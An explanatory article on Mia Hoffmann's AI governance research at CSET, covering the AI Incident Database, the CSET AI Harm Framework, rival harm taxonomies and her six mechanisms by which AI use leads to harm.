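# Mia Hoffmann on AI harms, incident tracking and the EU AI Act

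## Mia Hoffmann's work and the incident records behind it

Mia Hoffmann is a researcher in AI governance, the field that studies the laws, standards and institutions meant to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. She is a non-resident fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center at Georgetown University, where she was a research fellow from November 2022 to October 2025. Her work has two main strands. She studies recorded cases of harm from AI, asking what should count as such a harm and how it came about, and she explains the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, to a largely American policy audience. Both strands bear on whether rules written in advance address the ways AI hurts people in practice.

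Hoffmann's work on harm relies largely on the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, non-profit collection of cases that come mainly from news reports. How cases get into the database determines what she or anyone else can conclude from them.

### Career and publications

Hoffmann is an economist by training, with a bachelor's degree in international economics from the University of Tübingen and a master's in economics from Lund University. Before CSET she worked at the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, and at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels. She studied what leads firms to adopt AI, what holds them back and, according to her author page at Tech Policy Press, the implications for jobs and workers. She came to the subject through AI's use in ordinary companies, and her later writing keeps that interest in who uses a system and where. CSET's biography lists no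 current post besides the fellowship.

Hoffmann's earliest main report, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), appeared in July 2023. It presents the CSET AI Harm Framework, a set of definitions for deciding whether an event counts as harm from AI. Her co-author, Heather Frase, led CSET's research on AI assessment at the time. That September, CSET published Hoffmann's blog post *The EU AI Act: A Primer*, which she updated after EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the law in December. When the Act came into force in August 2024, she wrote about the long implementation period still ahead.

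In early 2025, Hoffmann published two opinion pieces with her colleague Owen J. Daniels. One, which Mina Narayanan of CSET also co-wrote, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and discussed whether the Paris AI summit would produce a common approach to governance or be just another conference. The other was about the EU's changing role in global AI policy. In July 2025, she wrote about the EU's new Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models.

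In the autumn of 2025, she also co-wrote two reports outside both strands. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* condenses many voluntary standards and best practices into one framework, for organizations that lack the time, money or expertise to sort through them. The second covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download. Hoffmann and her co-authors reviewed more than 250 scientific publications whose research required access to these parameters, and sorted the ways researchers used them into a taxonomy.

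*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), her most developed work on harm, came out in October 2025, the month she left the research staff. It draws on the AIID to describe six recurring ways the use of AI leads to harm.

### How the AI Incident Database works

An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database (AIID) covers "harms or near harms realized in the real world" and compares itself to databases in aviation and computer security that exist so people can learn from past failures. Its *About* page names the US aviation regulator as a precedent. But the AIID's editors have to rely on information that is already public, whereas air accident investigators can demand flight recorders and maintenance logs.

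The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the database, which opened in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, meaning a public document such as a news article or an academic paper, and the Collaborative also searches for cases itself. Reports about the same event are grouped into a single numbered incident, as Booth explained in TIME (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026). By June 2023, the database held more than 2,500 reports on just over 540 incidents, according to Hoffmann and Frase.

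An incident is therefore a unit of reporting, and it can contain any number of harms. Hoffmann notes in a footnote that some entries correspond to one documented harm, while others follow a news story that had already grouped related cases. Entries can thus differ greatly in scale. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan, in which prosecutors say a ring used voice-cloning software to cheat more than 20,000 people out of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million). That scam counts as one entry, while two sets of apparently AI-generated airport videos from Kosovo count as two (Incidents 1515 and 1516). One set shows voters from abroad who support the politician Albin Kurti, and the other shows voters who oppose him.

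The database's editors vouch only that someone published an account of harm involving AI, not that the harm happened as described. Most titles in the database contain "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly", which is warranted because many entries rest on a lawsuit or a single news story.

### How fast the record has grown

Hoffmann's October 2025 report put the total at more than 1,200 incidents, 279 of them added since the start of that year. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, publishes a summary of new entries every three months. His *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reached incident 1253 at the end of October. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) added 108 numbers for November to January, the May 2026 roundup added another 109, and the August 2026 roundup added 148 for May to July. By mid-November 2026, the newest entries on the home page had numbers as high as 1828. The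 numbering may not match the exact total, but it implies some 575 additions in little more than a year, about as many as the whole database held in June 2023.

It is much less clear how much of this rise is growth in harm. Atherton told Booth that it partly reflects closer attention from the press. Backfilling, or adding older incidents later, also affects the counts. The batch for May to July 2026 includes a wrongful arrest in Maryland from 2021 and a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that totals for past years keep changing because of such additions.

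The editors' curiosity also affects which incidents they record. At least 15 of the 148 entries in that batch concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around the country's election, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backward in time. The August roundup says readers should not treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place or period.

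The rise in harm is probably still real, since AI use has spread very widely since 2022. But Hoffmann also argues that the surge in incidents suggests current approaches to prevention "may be falling short", and the data don't fully support this. She attributes the surge to wider deployment. If use grew faster than harm, each use became safer on average even though the number of incidents rose. Checking whether this happened would require knowing how often people used these systems without incident, which the AIID does not record.

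### What the record leaves out

Relying on journalists affects the mix of cases as well as their number. Hoffmann says that the database overrepresents incidents that grab attention or fit a current public debate. She suspects that, compared with deliberate misuse of generative AI, it underrepresents what she calls integration harm, in which a working system does damage because it does not suit its setting. The figures are at least consistent with this. Booth reports that since 2023 incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the AIID's entries, attributed 35 percent of all incidents to malicious actors but 57 percent of those reported in 2025. Fraud has surely become easier, but it also makes a better news story than badly chosen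 office software, and the database offers no way to separate the two effects.

When Hoffmann and Frase checked the AIID in March 2023, more than 99 percent of its reports were in English, and the rest were in ten other languages. They concluded that the database probably undercounts incidents worldwide and favors those in English-speaking countries. That figure is now more than three years old, and there are signs, including the Kosovo entries, that the database has since broadened its coverage. Of the five reports at the top of its home page in mid-November 2026, one came from Slovenia's medical chamber and another from the Japanese city of Toyooka, where a self-driving bus had hit a stone wall without injuring anyone on board. Only one of the five was a news story, and the other four were statements from organizations close to the events. Five reports prove little about a database of this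 size, but they suggest that its editors can find reports outside the English-language press when they look.

Incident reports in any language contain little technical detail, because developers rarely publish how they built a system. Booth found that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton gave the example of scams on Facebook or Instagram, where the coverage implicates Meta, which owns both, but leaves out which tools the scammers used. This is an obstacle for Hoffmann because an outsider often cannot tell whether a criminal misused an ordinary model or someone built one for the crime, and the two cases need different remedies.

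The same secrecy hides most of what goes wrong before release. MIT's tracker classed only 2 percent of incidents as pre-deployment, which fits Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 warning that the AIID probably underrepresents such cases. This gap makes it harder to learn which precautions work, because faults that testers catch in time are examples of precautions working and are the least likely to reach the database.

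Some harms never take the form of an incident. Hoffmann lists the energy that AI consumes, the damage to education when students rely on it too heavily, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. A generation of students who have chatbots write their essays may learn less, though a single such essay is hardly an incident. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* gives labor displacement as another example of a harm that a scale for rating individual incidents cannot capture. Hoffmann's earlier research in Brussels was on a closely related subject. The AIID has entries about particular layoffs, but determining whether AI lowers employment or wages across an economy requires labor statistics, not just news stories.

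These gaps matter more for some uses of the record than for others. One well-documented case is enough to show that a particular route to harm exists, and a few dozen can show that it recurs across industries and kinds of system. Hoffmann mostly uses the AIID in this way, and it works well for that purpose. The record is a poor guide to how common each route is, and a worse one to the total amount of harm. Atherton says that all the world's reporting captures only "a fraction" of that total.

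### Other databases and their counts

Besides the AIID, Hoffmann and Frase list the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC), the AI Vulnerability Database, which sorts cases into problems of security, ethics and performance, and a database of AI lawsuits at George Washington University. Small non-profits or groups of volunteers maintain most of them. In 2023 the AIID and AIAAIC both recorded a steep rise in incidents, but their totals differed substantially. Hoffmann and Frase attribute the difference to differing definitions of AI harm and different ways of collecting cases. Judging by its full name, AIAAIC may include controversies that involve no harm and automation that involves no AI.

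The gap is far wider with the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has built since then. The monitor draws on a large news feed, and AI-generated notes explain why each event qualifies. It listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards around the start of October 2026 and about 19,565 by early December. That increase of nearly 1,600 in two months is close to the total the AIID had numbered in six years.

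The explanation is mostly automation and the word "hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to harm later. The monitor's entries for 29 September 2026 include a McKinsey forecast that AI and automation could force about 11 million American workers to change occupations by 2035, and a Bank of America warning that a Meta shopping agent might cut into Apple's App Store revenue. No one had yet been harmed in either case, and neither resembles the "near harms" that the AIID aims to index.

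Even the direction of the trend depends on the measure. The OECD notes that AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news, so people could cite its findings for or against the claim that AI is becoming more dangerous.

Hoffmann and Frase proposed that each organization keep the definitions it needs for its own purpose, write them down and build them on a common structure, so that others can see where two counts differ and why. They did not try to settle which database counts correctly. The idea has had some uptake. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to rate the severity of harm in each AIID incident, took ten of its thirteen categories of harm from the CSET taxonomy.

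## How the CSET framework decides what counts as an AI harm

Hoffmann and Frase wrote the CSET AI Harm Framework to make explicit how databases' definitions of harm differ. They drew on a year in which CSET staff classified about 100 AIID incidents, and on talks with other organizations, including the OECD and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

An annotator using the framework reads the reports on an incident and looks for four elements: an entity, a harm event or harm issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between that system's behavior and the harm. The incident counts as an AI harm only if all four are present, in which case the annotator goes on to record what kind of harm it is.

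An entity can be a person, a group, a company, a place, a product or the natural environment. CSET calls a case a harm event if harm definitely occurred, and a harm issue if it did not but there was a reasonable probability that it could have. CSET's term "AI harm" covers both, so a total count of AI harms can include cases in which no harm occurred.

### The direct link

An AI system need not be the only cause of a harm, but Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred if the system had not been involved or had behaved differently. They give two accidents as examples. In 2017, a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had failed to deploy its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI did not contribute to the crash, so this was not an AI harm. In 2018, a self-driving Uber hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. This was an AI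 harm because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians and therefore recognized the victim late.

The Delhi case is less clear-cut if the wording is read literally, because without the AI the train would have needed a driver, who might have braked. Hoffmann and Frase address this in their glossary, where they add that the harm must be linked to the AI's own functioning, not just to a system that includes AI. CSET gives two everyday examples in an explainer on the framework. If a child dials an expensive number at random on a phone that has an AI assistant, the assistant has no link to the bill. The link is direct if a hiring tool uses applicants' names to recommend candidates and the results are discriminatory.

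An AI system does not have to malfunction to be linked to a harm. Deepfake pornography counts as an AI harm even though the software does what its user wants. Damage from a system that works as designed and is used as intended can also count. Hoffmann's later work on six mechanisms of harm starts from these different ways that harm can arise.

The people who classified incidents used a weaker version of the test. According to the field definitions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, they were to answer "yes" if the harm "may not have occurred" had the technology acted differently, which is a much lower bar than "would not". A third answer, "maybe", was for cases where the link was unclear.

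The softer wording may reflect what annotators can know from press reports. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, including Frase, argue in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that such a counterfactual question sometimes can't be answered. The database's current rule, set out in Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), falls between CSET's two versions. It tells editors to ask whether the harm would "probably" have occurred in substantially the same way without the system. That seems about as strict as a test can usefully be for a record built on news stories.

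### Tangible and intangible harm

After finding a harm, the annotator classifies it as tangible or intangible. Tangible harm is material, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterward. The suggested categories are financial loss, harm to people's health or safety, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. Intangible harm usually cannot be observed directly, even when its cause and effects can. Its suggested categories are detrimental content, bias and differential treatment, and violations of privacy, of human or civil rights, or of democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a child who comes across a violent video on YouTube. A bystander can see the video and the child's tears but not the harm itself, which could occur without tears.

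The CSET framework separates tangible harms from intangible ones because people agree more readily on whether someone's arm was broken than on whether someone's rights were violated. Combining the two would make the data on tangible harms less reliable.

Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but one incident can involve both. The Dutch Tax Authority used a risk prediction system to detect childcare benefits fraud and wrongly accused thousands of families. It stopped their payments and many fell into debt, which is a financial loss and therefore a tangible harm. The system also treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor, so the authority disproportionately accused immigrant families. This differential treatment is an intangible harm.

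Setting the boundaries of this case is harder than classifying it. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the algorithm became part of the decision process. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because many of the children went into foster care. An editor could record the case as one incident or as thousands, one for each family. The framework has no rule for this, so whoever runs the database has to decide.

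### Events, near-misses and issues

Hoffmann and Frase explain the levels of harm with a self-driving car whose AI fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. Suppose the car drives through the light:

- If it hits and injures a pedestrian, this is a harm event.
- If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near-miss. Harm was imminent, and only luck or an unusual intervention prevented it.
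- If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue without imminent potential for harm. Nobody was in danger, but the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later.

All three cases have the same defect and need the same repair. An engineer who studied only the injuries would miss most of the warnings. Events also show whether existing precautions work and can reveal harms that nobody had anticipated.

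Atherton and McGregor now count an event as a near-miss only if something outside the system stopped the harm. For example, it is a near-miss if a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because its own safeguard worked.

Potential harm without imminent danger is a very broad category, and the 2023 paper sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable probability". CSET's explainer further divides potential harm into probable, implied and speculative harm. Harm is probable when identifiable people are exposed to a known weakness in a system already in use. The example of implied harm is a 2020 study in which researchers trained a diagnostic AI on common X-ray datasets and found that it under-diagnosed some groups of patients. They had not tested any system in clinical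 use, but systems trained on the same data would probably share the fault. Harm from an American AI launching nuclear weapons by accident is speculative, because the United States has no AI in control of them.

### CSET's own version for the AI Incident Database

The framework is deliberately incomplete. It doesn't define AI, and users can add, merge or drop categories of harm. A depot that uses AI to prioritize vehicle repairs, for instance, could count lost time as a tangible harm. Hoffmann and Frase tell users to review their data and settle their goals, define every element, adapt the structure and write all of this down. They then tell users to test the adapted framework on a sample of incidents and revise it.

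The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy for AIID, the framework's worked example, defines AI as the capability of machines to learn and to perform functions that typically require human intelligence. This includes machine learning but excludes statistical formulas, rule-based algorithms and traditional automation.

This choice excludes some serious harms. A widely used equation for estimating kidney function included a multiplier for race, which led doctors to underestimate the risk to African-American patients. Health systems used it for decades, and it probably affected the care of tens of thousands of people. Hoffmann and Frase accept that the equation is directly linked to harm, but they exclude it because it is not AI. They also cite the Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, as tangible harm involving an algorithmic system, but the framework would probably exclude them for the same reason.

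The taxonomy also defines an entity differently for tangible and intangible harm. For tangible harm, the victim must be specific and potentially identifiable, such as a patient misdiagnosed by a faulty tool, though the annotator need not know the victim's name. For intangible harm, it is enough to be able to describe the group affected. For example, Google's AdSense showed ads for criminal-record checks more often on searches for names that suggested a Black person.

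CSET recorded only three kinds of intangible harm:

- detrimental content, such as misinformation and hate speech
- differential treatment based on a protected characteristic, such as race or sex
- harm to civil liberties, civil rights, human rights or democratic norms

Hoffmann and Frase chose these harms because they appear fairly often in the AIID, matter to policymakers and are relatively easy to assess. They left privacy violations and psychological harm for possible later editions.

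For these three, the taxonomy does not separate events from issues. It is harder to tell whether a harm happened or only might have happened when nobody can observe it, and news reports seldom contain enough detail to decide. A total for intangible AI harms therefore mixes actual cases with possible ones. The problem is smaller for discrimination, because annotators were instructed to mark it only on clear evidence. It remains for detrimental content, which, according to the same instructions, "in itself is often not harmful".

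### What the annotators produced

Two annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the results and checked a random selection before publication. By September 2023, Hoffmann and Frase had applied the taxonomy to around 70 incidents. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 a year later, and Hoffmann wrote of "more than 200" in 2025. In the notes to its online repository, CSET reports "nearly 300" between June 2022 and June 2024 and says that annotation has ended. The higher number may include work that never reached the public database, but none of these sources explains the difference. CSET did not pick the incidents at random, so their proportions are not reliable estimates for the AIID as a whole.

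The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* give figures for all annotated incidents and for those that meet CSET's definition of AI harm. Because an incident can belong to several sectors, the sector totals count entries rather than incidents. They fall by roughly a third, from 268 to 174, when the definition is applied. Law enforcement drops only from 16 to 14, while education drops from 15 to 6 and health and social work from 15 to 7, so adopting the definition would affect a researcher studying AI in schools much more than one studying the police. The charts do not show which of the definition's four elements the excluded cases lacked.

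### Flexibility against comparability

Hoffmann and Frase want data from different organizations to be comparable, but they let each organization define "AI" and "harm." Two organizations could both follow the framework and still disagree about whether the kidney equation and similar cases count as AI harm. Hoffmann and Frase rely on each organization to document its definitions.

Documenting definitions helps readers understand why two totals differ, but converting one total into the other requires going back to the individual incidents. CSET's data is well suited to this because annotators answered the questions about the AI system, the victim and the link between the system and the harm in separate fields. A researcher with a looser definition can filter the same records again without rereading the news stories. They couldn't do this if an organization published only its final count, however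 well it documented its terms.

Later researchers have not settled on CSET's link between an AI system and harm either. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that pools the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, also counts events in which an AI system led to harm only indirectly. The study documents its definition, as Hoffmann and Frase would want, but the definition includes cases that theirs would exclude.

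Documentation also cannot settle disputes between people who apply the same definition. In October 2020 a Scottish soccer club broadcast a match with an AI camera meant to follow the ball, but the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Hoffmann and Frase use the case to show that some people would call this an inconvenience, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. CSET's taxonomy does not record psychological harm, so the question does not arise there. Atherton and McGregor now tell AIID editors to leave out "ordinary friction", which might exclude such a case today, though the database lists this one as Incident 80.

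Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, but they do not say how often. According to Paeth and colleagues, repeated work on the definitions and examples reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children under its own scheme and measured agreement between coders on a random 150. Agreement on categories of harm was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on whether an incident carried a worst-case risk was only 0.58 on a similar measure. These figures don't transfer directly to CSET's annotators, but they support the decision not to separate events from issues for intangible harm, because coders seem to agree least about what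 could have happened.

### Severity and the MIT tracker

In CSET's taxonomy, scraped skin and a death both count as harm to physical health. The annotators counted how many people were injured or killed, but they had no general scale of severity. Hoffmann and Frase postponed adding such a scale, along with a measure of how widely a harm spreads, while research into suitable indicators continued.

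CSET had used a severity scale in its first taxonomy, which the AI Incident Database still displays as *CSETv0*. The scale rated 46 of 100 incidents as negligible and six as severe. It measured injuries, financial harm and political harm on the same scale, and it gave a harm that nearly happened the same rating as one that did. An incident in which a car almost killed someone could therefore be rated severe even if no one was hurt.

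MIT's AI Incident Tracker now supplies a more detailed scale. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tracker's first version rated harms in the ten categories borrowed from CSET. A language model first summarized the reports and identified the harms. In a separate step, it rated each harm using only a structured list, because commentary in the original articles had led to wrong ratings. Mylius does not treat a given level as equally bad across categories, which avoids the main weakness of CSET's early scale.

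MIT's current version has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, and adds three categories: psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Hoffmann and Frase had already named psychological harm as a possible addition.

Automation lets the MIT AI Incident Tracker cover about 1,600 incidents, several times as many as CSET's annotators covered in two years. The accuracy of its ratings is less certain. Spot-checks in 2025 suggested that about 20 percent of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now reports, in a forthcoming article, that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Yet the tracker's *How is AI harming us?* page states that a systematic validation study is not complete. Until the article is published, the ratings are best used to find incidents worth reading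 about.

The tracker follows CSET's harm categories more closely than CSET's test for what counts as harm. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed an export of 1,498 incidents and found three severity ratings for each type of harm: one for direct harm, one for indirect harm and one for harm inferred from the description. Only the first corresponds to what CSET intended to record. The tracker also links harms to victims more loosely than CSET does. The export lists alleged harmed parties for each incident, but, as *AI Harmonics* (2025) notes, the severity ratings do not specify which group suffered which harm. For the Dutch case, the ratings could show how serious the financial loss and the unequal treatment were, but not who suffered each.

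### A rival taxonomy

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides nine types of harm into 69 specific harms, from bodily injury to cultural dispossession. More than 25 volunteers working with the AIAAIC repository developed the taxonomy, which they wanted the general public to be able to use. In their comparison, CSET's framework lacks three of the nine types: autonomy, psychological and reputational harm. CSET's listed categories do omit all three, although Hoffmann and Frase mention psychological and reputational harm as possible additions.

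The rival scheme covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, so the kidney equation would qualify. It deliberately leaves causes aside and has no equivalent of CSET's direct-link test. This would matter little to a journalist looking for people hurt by automated decisions, but a regulator trying to learn which harms a rule about AI could have prevented would still have to establish the link between AI and the harm case by case.

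Abercrombie and colleagues treat potential harm more strictly than CSET's AIID taxonomy does. Annotators label every harm, including intangible ones, as actual or potential. A harm is actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and potential if they suggest it is reasonably likely. This gives annotators a usable rule for a distinction that CSET abandoned, but it makes the label depend on how a reporter phrased the story.

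The group's software calculated an agreement score for each incident, and the volunteers used low scores to find definitions that needed rewriting. They produced over 1,000 annotations in nine rounds between February and April 2024, but these covered only 39 incidents. Nobody outside the group had yet tested the scheme.

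## Six ways in which AI use leads to harm

CSET's annotators had to establish that an AI system's behavior led directly to a harm, but they did not have to classify how. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann examines the chain of harm, the series of events from deployment to the harm, and finds six recurring patterns. Three involve intentional harm (harm by design, AI misuse and attacks on AI systems), and three involve unintentional harm (AI failures, failures of human oversight and integration harm).

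Hoffmann first drew the mechanisms from the more than 200 incidents that CSET had already annotated. CSET had not picked those incidents at random, and the database had grown by more than half since she began in 2023, so she then classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check that the mechanisms still fitted. One incident can involve several mechanisms.

The categories are useful mainly for identifying whose behavior a remedy has to change. This often requires distinguishing a system's developer from its deployer and its users. If an insurance company runs a customer service chatbot on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the insurer is the deployer and the insurer's customers are the users.

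### Harm that someone intends

Harm by design occurs when a developer builds a system to do something harmful, such as a "nudify" app that makes fake nude images of real people without their consent. The software works as both the developer and the user intend. The AIID contains dozens of incidents involving sexual deepfakes, and Hoffmann notes that the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. She suggests prohibiting the development and deployment of systems for uses that society finds unacceptable.

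Autonomous weapons and military targeting systems belong in the same category because their purpose is to harm, but armed forces may use them lawfully. The aim for these systems is to limit harm to what is necessary. Hoffmann wants organizations to specify when staff may rely on an automated decision and who is responsible for it, and she wants independent bodies to investigate suspected violations. She also includes allegations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their search rankings to favor their own products. Banning ranking systems would not help, since shoppers need some kind of ranking, so antitrust law is the more obvious remedy.

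In AI misuse, the developer intends no harm, but a user sets off the events that lead to it. One of Hoffmann's cases involves no generative AI. Antisemitic groups online labeled pictures of portable ovens on wheels "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search put those pictures at the top of its results for the phrase. The algorithm matched the words in a query to the words near an image, as it normally does. No such product exists, so there were no genuine pictures to rank above the planted ones.

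Most of the remedies Hoffmann discusses for misuse concern generative models. Developers can restrict what a model produces, limit access to their most capable models and use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They should find out whether the model can do a malicious task, how well, and how much it adds to existing tools. She doubts that technical fixes can be enough. A model lacks the context to recognize malicious intent, so guardrails strict enough to stop phishing emails will probably block some honest emails too. These measures would have done little about the image search, where the offensive pictures came from users and not from a model. Google would have needed a way to detect search phrases with almost no genuine results.

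Attacks on AI systems exploit a weakness in the system itself. The attacker may want to extract confidential information, make the system perform badly or stop it from working. Most of the attacks in the AIID took place in experiments and hurt nobody. In one, researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could let an attacker steer a car into oncoming traffic. In CSET's terms, a finding like this is at most a harm issue. In practice, attackers often want to bypass a generative model's safeguards to misuse it, and the incident then involves both mechanisms.

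Conventional software security relies heavily on finding and patching flaws, but Hoffmann explains that this works less well for machine learning. A patch may not exist, may cost too much or may open another weakness, and a defense against one attack often fails against a similar one. She advises developers and deployers to assume that attackers will compromise part of the system, and to build in enough redundancy that no essential output depends on a single input.

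### Harm that nobody intends

In an AI failure, the system itself makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output. Arkansas, for example, used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. The algorithm worked from answers to a questionnaire. Many people lost hours although their health and needs had not changed since the previous year. A lawsuit revealed that the software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and, by Hoffmann's account, miscalculated the hours of more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor had found the errors, despite continuing complaints.

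Better testing and agreed standards would prevent some failures, but Hoffmann expects developers and deployers to skip expensive tests unless the law requires them. She also thinks some failures are inevitable, so she wants deployers to offer a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision. This might well have worked in Arkansas, because the people who lost care knew something was wrong before the agency did. A complaints procedure is less useful to people who never learn that an algorithm affected them.

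Human oversight fails when the person responsible for catching a system's mistakes does not catch them. Immigrants to the United Kingdom had to prove their English, and one way was to take a test from the testing organization ETS. ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test on behalf of several candidates. According to Hoffmann, the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious over three years. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid. They invalidated more than half of the flagged tests and called the rest questionable. The British government then canceled the visas of people on the resulting list and began deportations.

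The software almost certainly failed too, since it is hard to believe that nearly every candidate cheated. But ETS had reviewers to catch such failures. Hoffmann thinks two biases probably influenced them: automation bias, the tendency to see a machine's output as more objective than it is, and anchoring bias, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A reviewer who checks one test at a time may also not notice that the software flags almost everything, which would have been obvious from the totals.

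Sometimes a reviewer has good reasons not to overrule the system. NarxCare, for example, gives American patients a risk score for opioid misuse. Many states require doctors to consult it before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can see the data without a warrant. Hoffmann reports that doctors who fear for their licenses rely heavily on the scores, and that patients in chronic pain have struggled to get medication. Teaching these doctors about automation bias would not remove their fear of losing their licenses.

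She has no proven remedy for the biases either. Explanations of a system's output can make people rely on it more, and people who know more about AI may distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. She recommends more experiments and interfaces that suit human attention spans and reaction times. In many of the crashes that American regulators investigated, driver-assistance software handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

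Integration harm starts when someone puts a working system into a setting it does not suit. In 2016, Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, which detects the sound of gunfire. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, who found that over the following six years the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase. This left officers less time for emergency calls from the public, so they set out for those calls later, took longer to arrive and were less likely to make an arrest. The callers who waited had no contact with ShotSpotter, so they had no reason to complain about it.

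A more accurate detector might not have solved this problem, because officers spend time on correct alerts too. Hoffmann proposes an impact assessment, in which the deployer studies the setting and consults the people affected before committing to a system. In Chicago, a useful part of that assessment would have been to multiply the expected number of alerts by the time officers spend on each.

Integration harm is sometimes hard to tell from harm by design. Starbucks used software that matched workers' shifts to predicted store traffic. This saved money but left staff with short notice of their shifts and widely varying hours. Hoffmann calls this integration harm because Starbucks probably did not set out to cause hardship, though the company could easily have foreseen it. She accepts that intention is a matter of degree and that outsiders rarely know what a company considered. She treats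 unclear cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

### Results from the random sample

AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 others, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built the system to cause harm or misused an ordinary one. Overall, most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms.

AI failures contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, which suggests a share of between 38 and 51 percent for the whole database, allowing for sampling error. That is a reasonable estimate for the AIID, but not for harm in the world, because the database depends on news reports. The estimate also averages over many years, so intentional harm may make up most of the newer entries even if Hoffmann is right about the record as a whole. An earlier version of MIT's tracker attributed more than half of the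 incidents reported in 2025 to malicious actors.

Her rule for unclear cases also adds to the unintentional total. She does not report how many incidents she classified using this rule, so readers cannot know whether the majority depends on it.

The sample is a useful but not very demanding test of the six categories. It shows that Hoffmann could apply them to newer incidents, which matters because generative AI spread quickly after CSET began its annotation. Her claim that the mechanisms "comprehensively describe" the pathways to harm in the AIID is less impressive than it sounds. Integration harm covers almost any unintended harm from a system that works and that nobody has attacked or misused, so few incidents could fall outside the six categories.

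A stronger test would have two people classify the same incidents independently and measure how often they agree, but Hoffmann reports no such measure. Another 48 incidents, nearly a quarter of the sample, remained unresolved because public reports gave too little detail to distinguish harm by design from misuse. Regulators will often need information from companies before they can act on the distinction.

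### Capability as a predictor of harm

Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm so far "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". She is criticizing policies that focus on the most capable models, which regulators often identify by how much computing power was used to train them. Later in the report she writes, more cautiously, that a system's propensity to harm is "not always tied to its capabilities".

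Her cases support the cautious version of the claim. ShotSpotter detects one kind of sound and the Arkansas software calculated hours of care, yet both affected people's safety or health. A law that covered only the most powerful models would have missed them. Access matters too. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents involving nudify apps surged when the apps became easier to find. Hoffmann does not say whether the Arkansas software learned from data, and if it only applied fixed rules, CSET's own taxonomy would not count it as AI.

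To establish a correlation, Hoffmann would have had to measure how capable each system was and how widely people used it, and she did neither. Suppose people use 900 simple systems and 100 advanced ones, and 1 percent of the simple systems and 5 percent of the advanced ones cause an incident. The simple systems would then cause nine incidents and the advanced ones five, even though an advanced system would be five times as likely to do harm. Her counts also give a fatal crash the same weight as an offensive search result, and they reflect what journalists chose to cover.

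One of Hoffmann's own observations, however, suggests that capability matters for at least one mechanism, misuse. General-purpose models are more common than specialized systems among the misuse incidents in the AIID, and she explains that they are easy to misuse because they do many tasks well. CSET's one-page summary, *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"*, also concedes that the pattern may change as general-purpose models spread through the economy and public administration.

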